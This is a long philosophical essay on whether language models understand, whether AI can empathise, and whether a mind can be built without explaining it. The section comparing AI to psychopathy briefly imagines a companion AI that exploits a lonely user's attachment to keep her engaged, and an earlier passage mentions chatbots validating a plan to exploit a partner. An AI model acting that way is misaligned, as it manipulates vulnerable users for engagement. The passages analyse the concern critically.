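The man in Searle's Chinese room follows rules that somebody wrote, whereas a language model learns patterns from text. *Climbing towards NLU* (Bender and Koller, 2020) offers a thought experiment that fits language models better. Two English speakers, A and B, are stranded on separate islands and send each other messages through an undersea cable. A very intelligent octopus taps the cable. It has never seen land and knows no English, but it is good at statistics and eventually learns to predict how B will answer A. One day it cuts the cable and starts answering in B's place.

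The octopus handles small talk well. Then A invents a coconut catapult, sends instructions for building one and asks what B thinks. The octopus has never encountered a coconut, so it can only send the kind of praise that B usually sends. Later A writes that a bear is attacking and that A has only some sticks. The octopus cannot work out how to use sticks against a bear, and if A survives, A finds out that it is not B.

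Bender and Koller conclude that a system trained only on form (the words themselves) "has a priori no way to learn meaning". This follows partly from their definition of meaning as the link between words and what speakers intend to convey with them. *On Degrees of Freedom in Defining and Testing Natural Language Understanding* (2023) notes that systems that process only form then fail to understand by definition. No test result could therefore refute the conclusion. *The Dangers of Underclaiming* (2021) points out that the claim alone predicts nothing about how well a model will do on tasks that take place entirely in language.

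The octopus story predicts that hard enough questions will expose such a system. Bender and Koller also predicted that arithmetic would expose one. They gave the words "Three plus five equals" to GPT-2, a language model OpenAI had released in 2019, and when it could not finish the sum, they argued that no pure language model could. This prediction about arithmetic was wrong. Guerzhoy (2024), in *Occam's Razor and Bender and Koller's Octopus*, points to work by Nayoung Lee and colleagues, who trained small models from scratch on written sums. The models learned to add pairs of numbers that had not been among their examples, though they did badly with numbers longer than those they had trained on.

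The bear example is harder to judge. GPT-2 gave useless replies when Bender and Koller gave it a similar plea for help, while today's assistants offer sensible advice about bears and can suggest improvements to a catapult. But their training data includes a great deal of text about both, whereas the octopus had only two people's messages. Many were also trained on images and on people's judgements of their answers, so they did not learn from form alone. Their success refutes the expectation that language models would keep failing questions like these in practice, but it does not show how much of that success came from text alone.

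Guerzhoy also explains how the octopus might learn more than Bender and Koller allow. Early astronomers watched lights move across the sky without knowing what caused the motion, and Kepler worked largely from observations that Tycho Brahe had already collected. Many theories fitted the data, and astronomers chose between them partly by preferring simpler ones. The octopus could likewise look for the simplest world that would explain the messages. If it noticed that some words go with high tide, it could begin to decode talk about tides. Even without shared observations, it might recognise a number such as π.

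The example of π helps to explain why the prediction about arithmetic failed. The meaning of "three" depends largely on how three relates to other numbers, and text about sums contains those relations. "Coconut" also has relations to other words, but it refers to an object on a beach, and someone could know all the relations without knowing which object. An astronomer at least sees the lights he is theorising about, whereas the octopus has only the text. Guerzhoy concludes only that nobody has given a clear reason why the octopus could not learn what is going on above the sea.

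Some researchers think a system can learn most of what words mean from the relations between them. *The Representational Alignment Hypothesis* (2026) reviews findings that the internal codes language models use for words can be lined up with the codes vision models use for pictures, accurately enough to retrieve a visual concept from text. This is evidence that text carries much of the structure of the visible world. Whether it answers Bender and Koller depends on how the codes are matched. If researchers have to supply pairs of words and pictures, they are supplying the link that the octopus lacked. *The Singleton Fallacy* (2021) argues more broadly that people put their experience and knowledge into language, so learning from language is already learning about the world.

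### The functional account and the intentional stance

Functionalists think both Searle and his critics should be asking how a system is organised. Their best argument is a thought experiment about a patient, Otto, whose neurons fail one by one. Surgeons replace each with a device that responds to its neighbours exactly as the old neuron did. Otto's behaviour never changes. He still remembers his friends, follows a story and insists that he understands it. If understanding depends on living tissue, Otto's must fade or vanish at some point without changing what he says or does. Functionalists find it more plausible that he still understands, because his brain is still organised the same way.

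The best-known objection also involves replacing neurons. Ned Block imagined the people of China phoning one another in the same pattern in which neurons signal in a brain that is in pain. The functional account seems to imply that the country as a whole would be in pain even if no citizen were, which many people find incredible. Cole challenged this intuition by imagining that each of his own neurons is conscious. The neurons would find it just as incredible that their signalling produces a person who understands English, and they would be wrong. Our own intuitions about what many simple parts can produce together may therefore be unreliable.

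Daniel Dennett's account sets fewer requirements for how a system works internally. *Will AI Succeed?* (Rapaport, 2022) describes his "intentional stance" as a way of understanding a system's behaviour in terms of its beliefs, desires and goals. Dennett's standard example is a chess computer. The practical way to predict its next move during a game is to assume that it wants to win, knows the rules and can see the board, and then to look for the best move. Trying to predict the move from the physics of its circuits or from its program would be hopeless. For Dennett, a system whose behaviour we can reliably predict in this way has beliefs and desires in the only sense that matters.

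John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, had written that even thermostats can be said to have beliefs. Searle thought any study of the mind has to start from the fact that they don't, so a theory that says they do is false. Dennett accepted the thermostat as the simplest case of a thing with beliefs. He thought we gain almost nothing by attributing beliefs to one, since "it switches on below 18 degrees" predicts everything it does, but that we gain much more by attributing them to people. Someone who knew the position of every particle in a stockbroker's body, but had no notion of belief or desire, would miss the pattern that links all the different ways the stockbroker might place the same order.

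### Block's lookup table

In his 1981 paper *Psychologism and Behaviorism*, Block described a machine that poses a problem for judging understanding by behaviour alone. In his thought experiment, a test of understanding lasts an hour. The judge can type only so much in that time, so the number of possible conversations is finite. Programmers with unlimited time write out and store every conversation in which the machine's side makes sense. When the judge types a message, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with it and sends back the next line. When the judge replies, the machine finds one that begins with all three messages, and so on until the hour is up.

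Block's machine only finds entries in a list, yet it would pass any test of the length its list covers, including Turing's examination on the sonnet. If the judge tells it that her father has died, it sends back a kind and fitting reply that a programmer wrote years before, and nothing in the machine works out that she may be grieving. Block thought that the machine had the intelligence of a toaster, and that any intelligence in its answers belonged to the programmers.

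Nobody could build Block's machine, which would look up every reply in a stored list of conversations. Even if the judge had only 1,000 sensible things to say at each turn, thirty turns would produce 10^90 different conversations, far more than the roughly 10^80 atoms in the observable universe. Dennett took this to be a good defence of Turing's test, since any machine that actually passed would have to be doing something cleverer than looking up answers. Block replies that the size does not matter, because behaviourism is a claim about what understanding is. If a merely possible machine could behave perfectly without understanding, then understanding must be more than behaviour.

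Dennett's point and Block's are compatible, because good behaviour can be strong evidence of understanding without being the same thing. On the functional account, Block's machine lacks an inner state that forms in response to the news of the death and then affects many later replies, since each reply is a separate entry in the lookup table. Many functionalists therefore want to look inside a system before they credit it with understanding. Georges Rey complained that Searle had treated functionalism as if it ignored everything between input and output, when it "cares how things are done".

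A language model cannot be a complete lookup table. The Llama model that became Centaur has 70 billion parameters, far too few to store 10^90 conversations. It could still have memorised many common exchanges and handle the rest with something cruder than understanding, so researchers have to check which process produces a given answer. Keller and Eisenmann describe a case in which researchers traced how the model Claude 3.5 Haiku names the capital of the state that contains Dallas. The model first activated a representation of Texas, then used it to reach Austin. When the researchers replaced this with a representation of California, the model answered "Sacramento". A stored question-and-answer pair would have no middle step to replace. However, this kind of tracing works only for some prompts, and naming capitals is much easier than working out what a bereaved friend needs.

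### What each view accepts as evidence

A behaviourist should be persuaded that a model understands minds if it keeps track of what people think and feel in long, unscripted conversations and scores highly on new stories about false beliefs. Failures count just as directly against the model. If changing a few irrelevant words in the Sally–Anne story changes its answer, it doesn't respond as something that understands would. Measurements of what goes on inside the model don't matter to a strict behaviourist, though Dennett would welcome them as an explanation of why the intentional stance works.

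A functionalist will take the same scores as a reason to look further. A pattern inside the model that goes with grief in a story is a start, but a pattern can be present without affecting what the model does. The functionalist also wants to see that the friend's news produces the pattern, that the pattern shapes what the model says several messages later, and that replacing it changes those replies as expected, as replacing the pattern for Texas did.

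Someone who thinks understanding requires felt experience can accept all of this and remain unconvinced, since a system might have all these states and feel nothing. A model's statements about its feelings are poor evidence, because it learned to talk about feelings from people who have them. A tested theory of which physical or functional states come with experience would help. If the theory showed that organisation is enough, the functionalist's measurements would count as evidence of feeling. If it showed that biology is required, no measurement on a silicon chip could establish feeling. The same problem arises for creatures that behave exactly as we do. If experience makes no difference to behaviour, natural selection could not have favoured those of our ancestors who had it, and those who require it for understanding need to explain how we came to have it.

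## Philosophical arguments about machine empathy

Some philosophers expect machines to understand a grieving friend but deny that they could empathise with her. One group argues that empathy requires feeling something, or having the kind of body that feels. Another argues that empathy is something one person gives another, so even perfect words are worth less when they do not come from a person.

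### The claim that empathic AI is impossible in principle

In *In principle obstacles for empathic AI*, Montemayor, Halpern and Fairweather (2021) argue that no machine could have clinical empathy, which they define as imagining, guided by emotion, what a particular moment feels like to a particular patient. They limit their argument to medical and nursing care, and they grant that AI may become good at cognitive empathy.

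Suppose a patient says, very anxiously, that her headache kept coming back. A doctor who resonates with her anxiety feels something himself. For Montemayor and colleagues, this feeling sets a mood and calls up associations, both of which help him imagine what the headaches mean to her, which may be quite different from what they would mean to him. He can't resonate with her at will, but he can choose to pay attention, which often brings resonance and so helps him imagine her experience better.

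Montemayor and colleagues cite studies in which this kind of attention helped patients. Patients tend to drop emotional hints first and tell the full story only when they sense that the doctor has responded. They follow only about half of medical recommendations, but are more likely to follow them if they trust the doctor. That trust depends on sensing that the doctor is genuinely worried when they describe something worrying. Cancer patients who felt that their doctor empathised during the diagnosis sought treatment and support more actively.

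Montemayor and colleagues argue that better engineering would not give a machine empathy, because a machine can only represent a hypothetical patient and apply a rule to the data about the real one. They also draw on Wittgenstein's point that nobody concludes "I am sad" from noticing that his own head is hanging. They conclude that we don't understand other people by matching their expressions to our own inner states and inferring that they feel the same. They think a machine could only use this kind of matching.

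A language model learns about headaches and grief from what people have written and doesn't need to consult its own states first. It may still be inferring what someone feels, but if theory-theory is even partly right, people do this too, so inference alone does not distinguish the model from a person.

Montemayor and colleagues consider whether a machine could have "empathy*", which would achieve the same results as human empathy by other means. They argue that wanting to help makes a person notice what matters, and that AI has no such motivation, so it can only "care" by accident.

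The phrase "by accident" seems wrong. A pocket calculator has no wish to get sums right, but its answers are not accidental, because a different sum would have produced a different answer. If a system's replies depend on what the patient needs in the same way, they don't meet those needs by luck either. The more serious objection is that the system may still have no reason of its own to help. But to make this an objection in principle, Montemayor and colleagues would have to show that no machine could ever have such a motive, and they mostly just assert it.

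They deny that their argument is about felt experience. The patient has to feel something, they write, but the giver of empathy "needs no qualitative states". A footnote adds that the objection would also apply to a conscious silicon machine, because it would lack the social and emotional motivation. Elsewhere in the paper, however, they say that empathic attention is rooted in biological experience, and that simulated empathy misleads patients because it does not come from a biological agent. A later restatement, quoted in Briefly's *Empathic Solutions to Artificial Intelligence Problems?*, again mentions the biological roots of emotion but adds that the issue is "not merely the biochemical substrate".

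If motivation is what matters, biology may just be how humans acquire it, and a machine might acquire it another way. If biology itself is required, Montemayor and colleagues face Searle's problem of saying which biological powers matter.

The clinical studies don't settle this, because the benefits depend on what the patient senses. A bored doctor who convincingly acted interested might get the same full history and the same trust.

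### Whether an emotion has to be felt

The philosopher Catrin Misselhorn does rest her case on felt experience. In The Conversation's *Empathetic AI has more to do with psychopathy than emotional intelligence*, she sets three conditions for genuine empathy:

- Congruence: the empathiser feels what it is like to have the other person's emotion.
- Asymmetry: he has the emotion only because she has it, and it suits her situation better than his.
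- Other-awareness: he is at least dimly aware that the feeling is about someone else.

A man who is sad because his friend's father has died can meet all three conditions. Two parents who are delighted by their son's progress fail the second, because each has the same reason to be happy. Emotional contagion fails the third.

Misselhorn argues that machines fail the first condition because they do not know what it is like to feel anything, so there is no need to consider the other two. Her conclusion follows from her definition and the premise that machines feel nothing. Many people would accept that premise about today's systems, but without a tested theory of felt experience, she cannot be certain that it is true of them, let alone of every future machine.

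Vaidya (2024), in *Can machines have emotions?*, questions the definition instead. What he calls the naïve argument holds that emotions are essentially tied to feelings and machines cannot feel, so machines cannot have emotions. He disputes the first premise. Emotions typically involve a feeling, changes in the body and a judgement or attitude, but Vaidya holds that only the judgement is essential to anger. His evidence is that people can regulate their emotions. If the grieving woman's brother missed the funeral, she could calm down completely, with a steady pulse and no hot feeling in her chest, and still be angry with him because she judges that he wronged the family.

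On this view, a machine that can make such judgements can be angry. Vaidya limits the claim to machines with general intelligence and excludes rage, which he thinks does require a feeling. He argues only that machine anger is possible given the nature of machines and emotions, so he doesn't need to show that any existing system is angry.

If Vaidya is right, a machine might be angry on a friend's behalf, which would be a kind of affective empathy without felt experience. Sadness is harder to account for in this way. Martha Nussbaum, the best-known defender of the view that emotions are judgements, thinks they are judgements about what matters for one's own flourishing. A machine can state that the death of the woman's father is a terrible loss, but unless her life matters to the machine in some way, it may only be describing her grief. Vaidya's argument is therefore a stronger objection to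 Misselhorn's position than to that of Montemayor and colleagues, who rely on motivation and say their position is compatible with judgement-based views of emotion.

### Having a body and a human life

Sherry Turkle, an MIT sociologist who has studied people's relationships with computers for decades, says machines offer "pretend empathy", a charge she repeats in a 2026 book. In a 2012 talk, she described a woman in a nursing home who had lost a child and was confiding in a robot shaped like a baby seal. The robot seemed to look into her eyes and follow the conversation, and it comforted her. This amazed many people but troubled Turkle, because the woman was trying to make sense of her life with a machine that had no experience of a human life.

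Montemayor and colleagues summarize Turkle's position as the claim that simulated intelligence may be intelligence, but simulated emotion cannot be emotion. Defending this claim requires a reason for treating the two differently. A simulated calculation gives a real answer, but a simulated rainstorm makes nothing wet, so the claim depends on which of these emotion resembles. If Vaidya is right, anger is more like the calculation. The robot seal is an easy case for Turkle because it understood nothing the woman said. A language model would follow her story, but it cannot lose a child because it has none.

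Life history also matters by degrees among people. A young nurse with no children can comfort a bereaved mother, presumably because she can extrapolate from other losses of her own, though extrapolating may also lead her to do it badly.

Stewart (2024) attributes the difference between humans and AI to the central nervous system in *The human biological advantage over AI*. When people are afraid, their hearts speed up, their pupils widen and blood moves to their muscles. Stewart argues that only a being that goes through this can fully appreciate what its actions do to others. He also claims that a nervous system can't be manufactured or simulated and has to be grown.

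Stewart's argument from the body describes how fear works in animals, but it doesn't show that nothing else could do the same job. Kathleen Chwalisz and colleagues (1988) found that people with spinal cord injuries, who had lost much of the feedback from their bodies, still reported intense emotions. This suggests that a racing heart is less essential than Stewart implies, and that anyone arguing from the body has to specify which part of it matters. The finding doesn't show that a computer could have emotions, because these people still had human brains and some bodily sensation.

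### What empathy costs the person who gives it

The psychologist Anat Perry argues that a person's empathy shows someone that they are important, which a chatbot's reply does not do. Her argument doesn't depend on identifying the right part of the body. She made it in *AI will never convey the essence of human empathy* (2023) and developed it with co-authors in *Considering the Role of Human Empathy in AI-Driven Therapy* (Rubin, Arnon and colleagues, 2024). Empathy is tiring, so people often avoid it when they can and tend to save it for those close to them. If a man sits up until two in the morning with a grieving friend, she learns that she is important to him. A chatbot has unlimited time and would respond to anyone else with the same enthusiasm, so its "essentially cost-free" reply tells her nothing about her importance to anyone.

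Perry also argues that chatbots lack felt experience. She told Nautilus that a chatbot that claims to feel a person's pain is "just faking it". The two arguments are independent, since a machine could conceivably feel something without giving anything up.

*Empathy as a predictive signal* (2026), a newer version of the argument, proposes that genuine empathy changes what people expect about closeness and later commitment, but does so less when it becomes easy, automated or outsourced. A friend who sits up late with a grieving woman, for example, will probably also drive her to the funeral. This version applies to people as well as machines. If a friend has a chatbot write his condolence letter, she can infer less from it about what he will do next week, even though a human sent it.

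Critics answer that the value of empathy can't depend on the recipient's attitude. A mother's empathy is good for her child whether or not the child believes in it, and therapy isn't worthless just because some people distrust psychologists. Attitudes also change, as they have toward animals, so people who now dismiss AI empathy may come to accept it.

These replies work against the claim that AI empathy is worthless merely because people think it is. They work less well against the argument that empathy has value because it takes effort, since that argument is about the giver. The mother gets up at night whatever the child believes. If people came to accept AI empathy as a sign of commitment when there was no commitment, they would be mistaken.

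The critics also deny that empathy is valuable because it is scarce. Yossi Hasson and colleagues (2022) found that people who came to see empathy as unlimited became more empathic, even toward members of other groups. The people they hugged are unlikely to have thought the hugs less genuine for that reason. But listening to someone still takes time, even for a person who believes empathy is unlimited.

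Their most interesting suggestion is an algorithm devoted to one person above everyone else. Perry could object that it would have been just as devoted to any other customer, but parents would also have loved whichever child they had, and nobody thinks less of their love for that. A better objection is that the algorithm gives up nothing for this person. Engineers could limit its time, but spending that time on the person would be a sacrifice only if the algorithm would rather do something else.

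Perry's argument doesn't cover everything people value in empathy. A therapist is paid to listen and would listen just as carefully to the next patient. Her patients may still find it a great relief that she understands them, even if they learn little about whether they are special to her.

### Whether simulated empathy is worth having

Perry and the three defenders of the in-principle argument helped write a joint letter, *Does it matter if empathic AI has no empathy?* (Shteynberg, Halpern and colleagues, 2024), which argues that it does. Their question is a version of one that Robert Nozick raised in 1974, when he imagined a machine that could give people any experience they wanted. Nozick thought most people would refuse to plug in for life because they want to have friends as well as the experience of having them. Likewise, the grieving woman may want someone to care about her, and feeling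 cared for is usually her evidence that someone does.

In a related argument about respect, Misselhorn says that giving a lonely old man a machine that simulates empathy treats him as an object, because it assumes that it doesn't matter whether anybody is really listening to him. *Why care resists coding* argues that care rests on mutual vulnerability, and that a clinician has to answer for what she says to a patient in a way that current AI systems do not. The objection applies mainly to systems that replace people, and much less to those that help a clinician who remains responsible.

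*In praise of empathic AI*, by Inzlicht, Cameron and colleagues, defends empathic AI by its effect on the recipient. They decline to argue about whether AI has empathy and focus instead on how expressions of empathy, "real or otherwise", can leave people feeling heard and cared for. The group includes Paul Bloom, who wrote *Against Empathy*, and they say they have disagreed in the past about whether empathy is a good thing.

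When Inzlicht and colleagues gave ChatGPT prompts inspired by classic empathy experiments, it did not avoid strangers, tire over time or favour one ethnic or religious group. It also declined to break rules of fairness for the person it was comforting, as people sometimes do. These were informal trials of one chatbot, and they did not measure what it felt. ChatGPT told the researchers that it couldn't share feelings as humans do.

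They concede that concealing that the empathy comes from a machine is dishonest, and that some users may feel cared for only if someone made an effort for them. They also grant that people who get used to a chatbot's tireless sympathy may find their friends' sympathy disappointing, and that a chatbot that validates everything may validate a plan to exploit a partner.

The two sides disagree less than their papers' titles suggest. Montemayor and colleagues accept that a patient who knows she is using software might benefit from a "smart journal" that comments on her feelings. They refuse to call this empathy, partly because health systems short of money might use the word to justify giving patients less time with people. The two sides still disagree largely about whether the software could bring the benefits of a caring doctor. Experiments on how people rate replies labelled as AI are relevant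 to this question.

If developers start from the intended use, as Schaich Borg and Read advise, the kind of empathy an AI system needs will vary. An assistant that reminds a woman with memory problems to take her pills and talks her through a confusing moment needs to track what she believes and what might upset her. It also needs to be accurate, since a wrong guess could put her in danger, but it probably doesn't need to feel anything. Long-term therapy may require more, because some clinicians think patients must sense real feelings in the person treating them.

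Definitions of empathy also differ in ways that matter for design. Some require an accurate understanding of the other person, while under others, someone who misreads a friend's mood but tries to comfort her still counts as empathetic. One view from therapy is that only the recipient can judge whether there was empathy. According to *Empathy in AI for Health and Care Settings*, health care usually defines empathy as understanding a patient's feelings and communicating that understanding. AI can plausibly meet that definition, and people who argue that AI can't empathise because it can't feel are applying a stricter standard than clinicians normally face.

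This approach helps a developer decide what to build, but it doesn't answer Shteynberg and colleagues. They could reply that no list of abilities is enough for a use that requires the patient to be right in thinking that someone cares.

### The comparison with psychopathy

Many writers compare a system that has cognitive empathy but no affective empathy to a psychopath. Montemayor and colleagues ask whether developers are creating "psychopathic" machines, and both Misselhorn and Stewart make the same comparison. Psychopathy is a personality pattern that includes callousness, manipulation, impulsiveness and a lack of remorse.

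James Blair and colleagues found evidence in psychopathic offenders that understanding what others think is separate from responding to their distress. In 1996 they reported that these men did as well as other offenders on a test of what characters in stories thought and meant. In 1997 they reported that pictures of people in distress produced a weaker skin response in psychopathic offenders than in others. Blair proposed that seeing someone in distress normally makes people stop hurting them. A child who hits another child and sees tears feels bad and stops. Someone who doesn't feel bad can carry on, or can learn to exploit the other child's distress.

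Applied to AI, the comparison predicts a system that notices how attached a lonely user has become, uses this to keep her talking, and continues even when she gets worse. It would apologise eloquently without changing its behaviour.

But a lack of affective empathy only partly explains how a psychopath behaves. He also wants things such as money, status or excitement, and he hurts people in pursuing them. Misselhorn points out that designers give artificial systems their purposes, such as keeping drivers calm, selling a product or winning votes. If a companion app exploits a lonely user because its makers profit from her attention, the motive is the makers'. A system with no more feeling but different training might urge her to ring her sister. Designers don't fully control the result, because training can produce aims that nobody chose. Either way, we can't infer a system's aims from its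 lack of affective empathy.

Concern for others can also restrain harmful behavior without shared feeling. A surgeon may feel very little of a patient's fear and still want her to recover. Stewart would reply that a machine's good conduct is unreliable because it could change as soon as a calculation came out differently. That worry is fair, but testing it requires observing how systems behave under pressure. Human feeling also restrains people unevenly, since they feel more for their own group and sometimes treat others unfairly for the sake of someone they pity.

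The comparison also assumes that a machine's condition is a more extreme version of the psychopath's. *The AI Side of the Human-AI Companion Relationship* (2026) argues instead that a language model has no emotional machinery at all, whereas a psychopath's is blunted. Harma Meffert and colleagues (2013) give some reason to take this distinction seriously. They showed psychopathic offenders videos of hands touching or hurting each other, and found less activity than in other men in brain regions that respond when a person experiences such things themselves. When they asked the offenders to try to feel what the people in the videos felt, much of this difference disappeared. At least some psychopaths may therefore have an ability they seldom use. Finding out whether a language model has anything comparable would require measurements inside models, since studies of offenders can't show this.

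### What a complete science of the mind would change

If scientists had a full, tested account of how human minds work, including which physical or functional states come with felt experience, we could tell whether Misselhorn is right that machines feel nothing and whether Stewart is right that a nervous system does something no chip could do. Until then, nobody can rule out what they deny, which leaves the more cautious conclusion of the recognising reading, that we can't yet tell.

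An account of how humans think would help with only part of Montemayor and colleagues' argument. We could learn from it what it takes to be motivated to help someone, and so whether a machine could be, but not whether hospitals should tell frightened patients that software is empathic.

Perry's argument about the effort empathy takes would hardly change, because it relies on the well-known fact that people have limited time and energy. Even a machine that demonstrably felt grief would fail her test if its owners could run a million copies of it, each as attentive to a stranger as the first was to the woman whose father had died.

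## Whether we can build a mind we cannot explain

Scientists cannot fully explain how the human mind works, so the argument that we therefore cannot build a mind depends on whether builders need that explanation. People argued that they do long before anyone had built an electronic computer.

### From Lovelace to Mitchell

In the 1840s, Ada Lovelace wrote about the Analytical Engine, Charles Babbage's unfinished mechanical computer. She thought it could not originate anything and could do only "whatever we know how to order it to perform". If that is true of every machine, nobody can build one that comforts the bereaved without knowing how to instruct it to do so. Turing replied that Lovelace had no evidence that the machines of her day could learn, but that this did not show that no machine could. He also said that machines often surprised him, because people who write instructions don't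 foresee all the consequences. This reply is weaker, because a pocket calculator can surprise someone who is bad at arithmetic without originating anything.

Turing also discussed the argument from informality of behaviour. According to this argument, humans are not machines because nobody can write rules for what a person should do in every situation. If a faulty traffic light shows red and green together, we might add a rule that it is safest to stop, but stopping may cause a new problem that needs another rule. Turing agreed that a complete set of rules seems impossible, but he rejected the conclusion because it confuses rules of conduct, which a person can know and follow, with laws of behaviour, which are laws of nature that apply to a body. Someone who finds the right words for a mourner may not be following any written rule, but their brain still obeys physics. A machine might likewise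 work in ways that nobody has written down as rules.

Polanyi's explanation for why such rules are incomplete was that we know more than we can tell. He thought even explicit knowledge depends on tacit knowledge, and Xu (2026), in *Michael Polanyi*, quotes him as saying that "a wholly explicit knowledge is unthinkable". A cook who follows a written recipe still has to know when the dough feels right. Programmers, similarly, can't easily write instructions for things they do without knowing how they do them, a problem the economist David Autor named "Polanyi's paradox" in 2014.

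Dreyfus was less absolute about the limits of AI than his reputation suggests. The RAND Corporation, an American research organisation, hired him to assess Allen Newell and Herbert Simon's AI work (Brey, 2001). In *Alchemy and Artificial Intelligence*, Dreyfus (1965) sorted intelligent activity into four types and argued that programmers could capture only two. He thought the other two would need an entirely different sort of computer, whose only existing prototype was the "little-understood human brain". Today's neural networks borrow loosely from the brain but run on ordinary digital computers, so one could cite them for or against his argument.

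Dreyfus's predictions about particular skills are easier to check. Lowney says that Dreyfus and the sociologist Harry Collins both claimed computers would never drive cars. Google's sister company Waymo has carried passengers in driverless cars since 2020. The cars need detailed maps and remote staff who can advise them, but Waymo built them without a full description of what a good driver knows. Papert (1968), in *The Artificial Intelligence of Hubert L. Dreyfus*, mocked Dreyfus for suggesting that a computer-controlled arm could not move fast enough to play ping-pong. In 2024, Google DeepMind reported that a robot arm trained largely in simulation had beaten every beginner it played but lost to every advanced player.

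Mitchell (2021), in *Why AI is Harder Than We Think*, draws the more modest conclusion that we understand intelligence too poorly to judge how far AI has come, which helps explain why the field has swung between high hopes and disappointment. She quotes Dreyfus's brother Stuart, who said that calling each success a step towards human-level AI was like claiming that the first monkey to climb a tree was making progress towards landing on the moon. People also misjudge which tasks are hard, because they don't notice how much their own minds do when they hold a conversation or walk down a crowded pavement.

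Mitchell opens with examples of technologies that had proved much harder to develop than expected, including conversational companions. Within about two years, millions of people were using them. Her example is now out of date, but this rapid change fits her explanation, since people who can't judge how far off a goal is may overestimate the distance as easily as underestimate it.

### The claim that human-level AI is mathematically impossible

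The entrepreneur Jobst Landgrebe and the philosopher Barry Smith go much further than Mitchell. Landgrebe and Smith (2019), in *There is no Artificial General Intelligence*, argue as follows:

1. There can be no mathematical model of the kind of behaviour that occurs in human dialogue.
2. Therefore no computer program can implement such a model.
3. Human-level AI would have to emulate human dialogue.
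4. Therefore there can be no human-level AI.

In *Why machines will still not rule the world*, Landgrebe and Smith (2026) defend the first step by arguing that human beings are complex systems, by which they mean systems that keep evolving, depend on their context and have no stable range of possible states. They also argue that human behaviour is non-ergodic, which means that the average from following one case over a long time can differ from the average across all possible cases at once.

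The physicist Ole Peters gives the example of a gambler who tosses a coin repeatedly. Heads multiplies her money by 1.5 and tails multiplies it by 0.6. The average of the two is 1.05, so she seems to gain 5% a round. But one head and one tail together multiply her money by 0.9, a loss of about 5% a round. If many people each start with £100 and play 100 rounds, a typical player is left with about 52 pence, while the expected average is about £13,150 because a few lucky players become very rich.

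Landgrebe and Smith apply this to machine learning. Training reduces a model's average error on a sample of examples, but developers want a low error on new cases. Statistical theory connects the two errors only if the new cases come from the same distribution as the sample. If human life keeps producing situations unlike those in the sample, a low error on past data doesn't guarantee a low error on future cases.

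However, the model may still work without that guarantee. *Why machines do not understand* (Landgrebe and Smith, 2023) compares a computer's imitation of the mind to a weather forecast, which captures only part of the weather. But people still find incomplete forecasts useful for making plans.

The coin game also shows that a computer can simulate some non-ergodic processes. A few lines of code can simulate the game exactly, because we know its rules. Landgrebe and Smith say that the game doesn't generalise to real complex systems. They argue that nobody can obtain the equations and measurements for such a system, which for a brain would mean specifying the state of roughly 10^26 particles. They don't claim that the system would be uncomputable if its dynamics were known. They have therefore returned to the missing-account argument, with the added claim that we will never have the account.

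Rapaport (2023), in *Is Artificial General Intelligence Impossible?*, objects that Landgrebe and Smith haven't proved this addition. They have nothing comparable to the proof that no program can decide, for every possible program, whether it will eventually stop. They show that no known mathematics can fully model complex systems, and cite Feynman and Heisenberg for the view that none ever will. Rapaport adds that the complex systems textbook they rely on describes such systems as algorithmic.

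He also doubts that anyone needs a complete model. An AI system doesn't have to copy a particular person's brain to perform within the range of human ability, and people themselves act on partial knowledge and make mistakes. Landgrebe and Smith reply that the human brain can respond suitably to non-ergodic events without preparation, and that this ability is intelligence. But as strict materialists, they accept that a physical system can do this although nobody has modelled the world for it. They would need to explain why no computer could do the same.

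Landgrebe and Smith's account of dialogue has held up poorly. Rapaport quotes their book as saying that it is impossible even to begin collecting enough data to train a network to reply suitably throughout any conversation. They expected inadequate models to miss a pun or answer an urgent cry for help with a routine question. Current assistants usually handle both. Landgrebe and Smith can call this a partial emulation, but to support the third step of their argument they then need to explain why human-level AI requires more.

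Opponents of Landgrebe and Smith cite a theorem that a large enough neural network can approximate any continuous function on a bounded domain as closely as we like. Landgrebe and Smith rightly point out that this doesn't show that training on limited data will find the right network. Iris van Rooij and colleagues claim to have proved that no practical method could find one for human-like behaviour.

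### Denning's argument from tacit knowledge

Denning (2027), in *Turing's Mistake*, relies on tacit knowledge instead of mathematics. From the quotations in the summary by Taylor & Francis, the argument runs like this:

1. A computer can work only with data and instructions in a physical form that it can process.
2. Human-level intelligence depends on tacit knowledge, which includes common sense, everyday dealings with people and things, feelings and perceptions, performance skills, and culture.
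3. People can't express this knowledge in words or symbols, and nobody understands how they hold it or knows what to measure in the body to find it.
4. Therefore nobody can encode it for a computer.
5. Therefore no computer will have it, and human-level AI may be out of reach forever.

The first step is true, but a computer can process both photographs and rules. A woman who can't explain how she recognises her mother's face can still sort a thousand photographs by whether they show her mother, and a neural network can adjust itself until it sorts them as she does. She has encoded her judgements without encoding the knowledge behind them, so the fifth step doesn't follow from the fourth. The computer scientist Subbarao Kambhampati wrote in Communications of the ACM in 2021 that AI had moved from tasks for which people have explicit knowledge to tasks for which they have only tacit knowledge.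 He attributed the change to the mass of labelled pictures, voices and texts that the internet had made available.

Denning's example of a violinist who can't explain her skill makes the same difficulty clearer. Some of her pupils may still become virtuosos by listening, practising and accepting correction. If tacit knowledge can pass between people without an explanation, the lack of one can't be what keeps it from machines.

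Denning accepts that neural networks form tacit knowledge that humans can't read, so his argument also needs the claim that this knowledge can't do what ours does. His reason is that a robot has no biological body, so even one that imitated the violinist couldn't grasp how she feels when she plays or how the audience feels when it listens. He may be right, but a robot that felt nothing might still play well. This part of his case gives better support to the claim that machines won't think and feel like humans than to the claim that they won't match human performance.

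Lowney (2026), in *AI and Body Knowing Revolution and Renewal in Philosophy*, describes the success of neural networks as a strong validation of Polanyi's account of how knowing happens, because the networks acquire skills without following explicit rules. But Polanyi also thought that tacit knowledge separated people from machines, which is harder to maintain if networks have acquired some.

### Learning and evolution

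Turing had already considered how to build a mind without programming all of it by hand. He could write about a thousand digits of program a day, and he estimated that at that rate sixty people would need fifty years to write a program that could play his imitation game, if they discarded none of their work. He suggested instead writing a program like a child's mind and then educating it. He hoped that a child's brain was like a new notebook, with little mechanism and many blank sheets.

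In Turing's proposal, a reward would make the machine more likely to repeat what it had just done, and a punishment less likely. He thought this would be very slow on its own, so he also wanted to give the machine instructions in a symbolic language. He tried the idea on a simple machine but did not consider the experiment a success. He expected the teacher of a learning machine to be "very largely ignorant of quite what is going on inside", and said Lovelace's view looks strange once we consider such a machine.

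Similarly, developers of language models have to understand how to make a network learn, but not how to do everything it learns to do.

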